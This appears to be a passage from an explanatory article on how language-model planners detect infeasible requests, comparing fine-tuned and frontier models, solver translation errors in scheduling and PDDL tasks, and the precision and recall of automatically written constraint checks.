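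ATLAS doesn't report the "unsat" verdict to the traveller in these tests. Choi and colleagues define the system's goal as producing a feasible plan or indicating that none exists, but it delivered a plan for every request, and more than half of those plans were invalid. The checker is also a language model, so an "unsat" verdict doesn't prove that no plan exists, and TravelPlanner has no impossible requests to test the checker on.

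Feedback from a user made a larger difference. In a test with live web searches, the researchers told ATLAS which constraints its plan had broken and let it try again. After three turns, its pass rate had risen from 26.1% to 83.9%. It rose partly because the feedback identified the violations, which a real traveller might not notice.

### Fine-tuning on infeasible problems

Training can also teach a model to answer "infeasible". Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 10,000 labelled problems for each task, about half of them infeasible. Simple counting rules identified some of the infeasible ones. For example, a problem is infeasible if its variables need more qubits than the chip has. The model learned to output either a solution or a declaration of infeasibility, without reasoning first.

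Its best version gave the right verdict on 99.9% of the quantum chip problems, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.2. That version makes eight attempts, accepts any solution that passes a validator, and otherwise takes a majority vote. The table's figures are percentages, except for the difference, which is in percentage points. It is calculated by counting every wrong verdict on a solvable problem as a false abstention.

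| Model | Infeasible problems recognised | Solvable problems recognised | Detection minus false abstention | Solvable problems with a valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, one attempt | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, eight attempts | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 23.4 |

GPT-5.2 already identified nearly all the infeasible problems, and the improvement came almost entirely from no longer rejecting solvable ones. So the result isn't evidence that fine-tuning gets a model to report conflicts it would otherwise leave out.

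The last column shows a more serious limit. With one attempt, the fine-tuned model correctly called 98% of the solvable problems feasible, but its solution worked for only 11.2% of them. It had learned to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones without learning to solve most of them.

The skill also transferred imperfectly. The model recognised 75.6% of the infeasible quantum chip problems in a set unlike its training data. It may have learned features specific to the training problems, such as how densely connected an infeasible network usually is. On a second task, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match, the best version's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time.

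The small model trained on *BANGLAPLAN* ended up answering "infeasible" to almost everything, but the model trained on quantum chip problems did not. The quantum chip training set was about 12 times larger, evenly balanced and limited to one kind of problem, and any of these differences could explain the better result.

### Wrong translations and false alarms

A solver's proof applies to the problem it receives, which may not be the problem the traveller described. If the language model leaves out the second night of the $500 trip, the solver will correctly calculate a cost of $430 for that input and certify a plan that actually costs $540. If the traveller has $550 and the model counts three nights instead of two, the solver will calculate a minimum of $650 and report that a feasible request is impossible. Both reports would look more trustworthy than a language model's guess because they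 come with a proof.

Such errors are common in scheduling. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested models on 300 problems from *SCHEDBench*, their earlier benchmark, and checked each schedule against the original data instead of relying on the solver's verdict. GPT-5.5's solver code led to a valid schedule for 53.3% of the problems and failed to run properly for only 5%. The remaining 41.7% ended in an invalid schedule or none. GPT-5.5 did slightly better without a solver, at 57.0%, but solver code raised Claude Opus 4.6's share of valid schedules from 4.7% to 56.7%.

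Giving a model fewer ways to make mistakes can help it produce valid plans. Sharma and Sharma designed a small language with seven kinds of statement, such as "task A comes before task B", and a fixed program that converts them into solver code. With this system, the share of valid schedules from Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.7% to 55.3%. But the program can't restore a constraint that the model left out.

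Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, give an example of a solvable task wrongly judged unsolvable. A model translated a delivery task into PDDL and listed the package, the truck and the destination, but left out a road between two locations. The truck couldn't move, so the planner found no plan. The planner's feedback identified the missing road, and the model added it.

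That repair is right only if the road exists. All the test problems were solvable, so a failed search always meant a faulty translation. If a request is impossible, a loop that edits the problem until the planner succeeds could add a road that doesn't exist and return a plan that depends on it. The system has to check each repair against the original request. When the request exists only in the user's words, the system can list the constraints it used and ask the user to confirm them.

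Learned checkers have a similar weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how well their automatically written checks agreed with the benchmark's own scoring program, using precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of violations that the checks caught).

| Check | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trip within budget | 100 | 100 |
| Enough time for transfers | 100 | 17 |
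| Restaurant with a requested feature nearby | 26 | 100 |
| No unnecessary product in the cart, hardest tasks | 14 | 71 |

The budget check was perfect because it only needs a sum and a comparison. About three in four alarms from the restaurant check were false. In a system like ATLAS, a false alarm that no revision can clear could make a solvable request look impossible.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore discarded any check with precision below 80% or recall below 55%, and the travel agent acted only on the most precise of the rest. This kept false alarms low but left many errors in transfer times uncorrected. The average travel score rose from 76 to 84, but the share of fully correct trips rose only from 28% to 30%.
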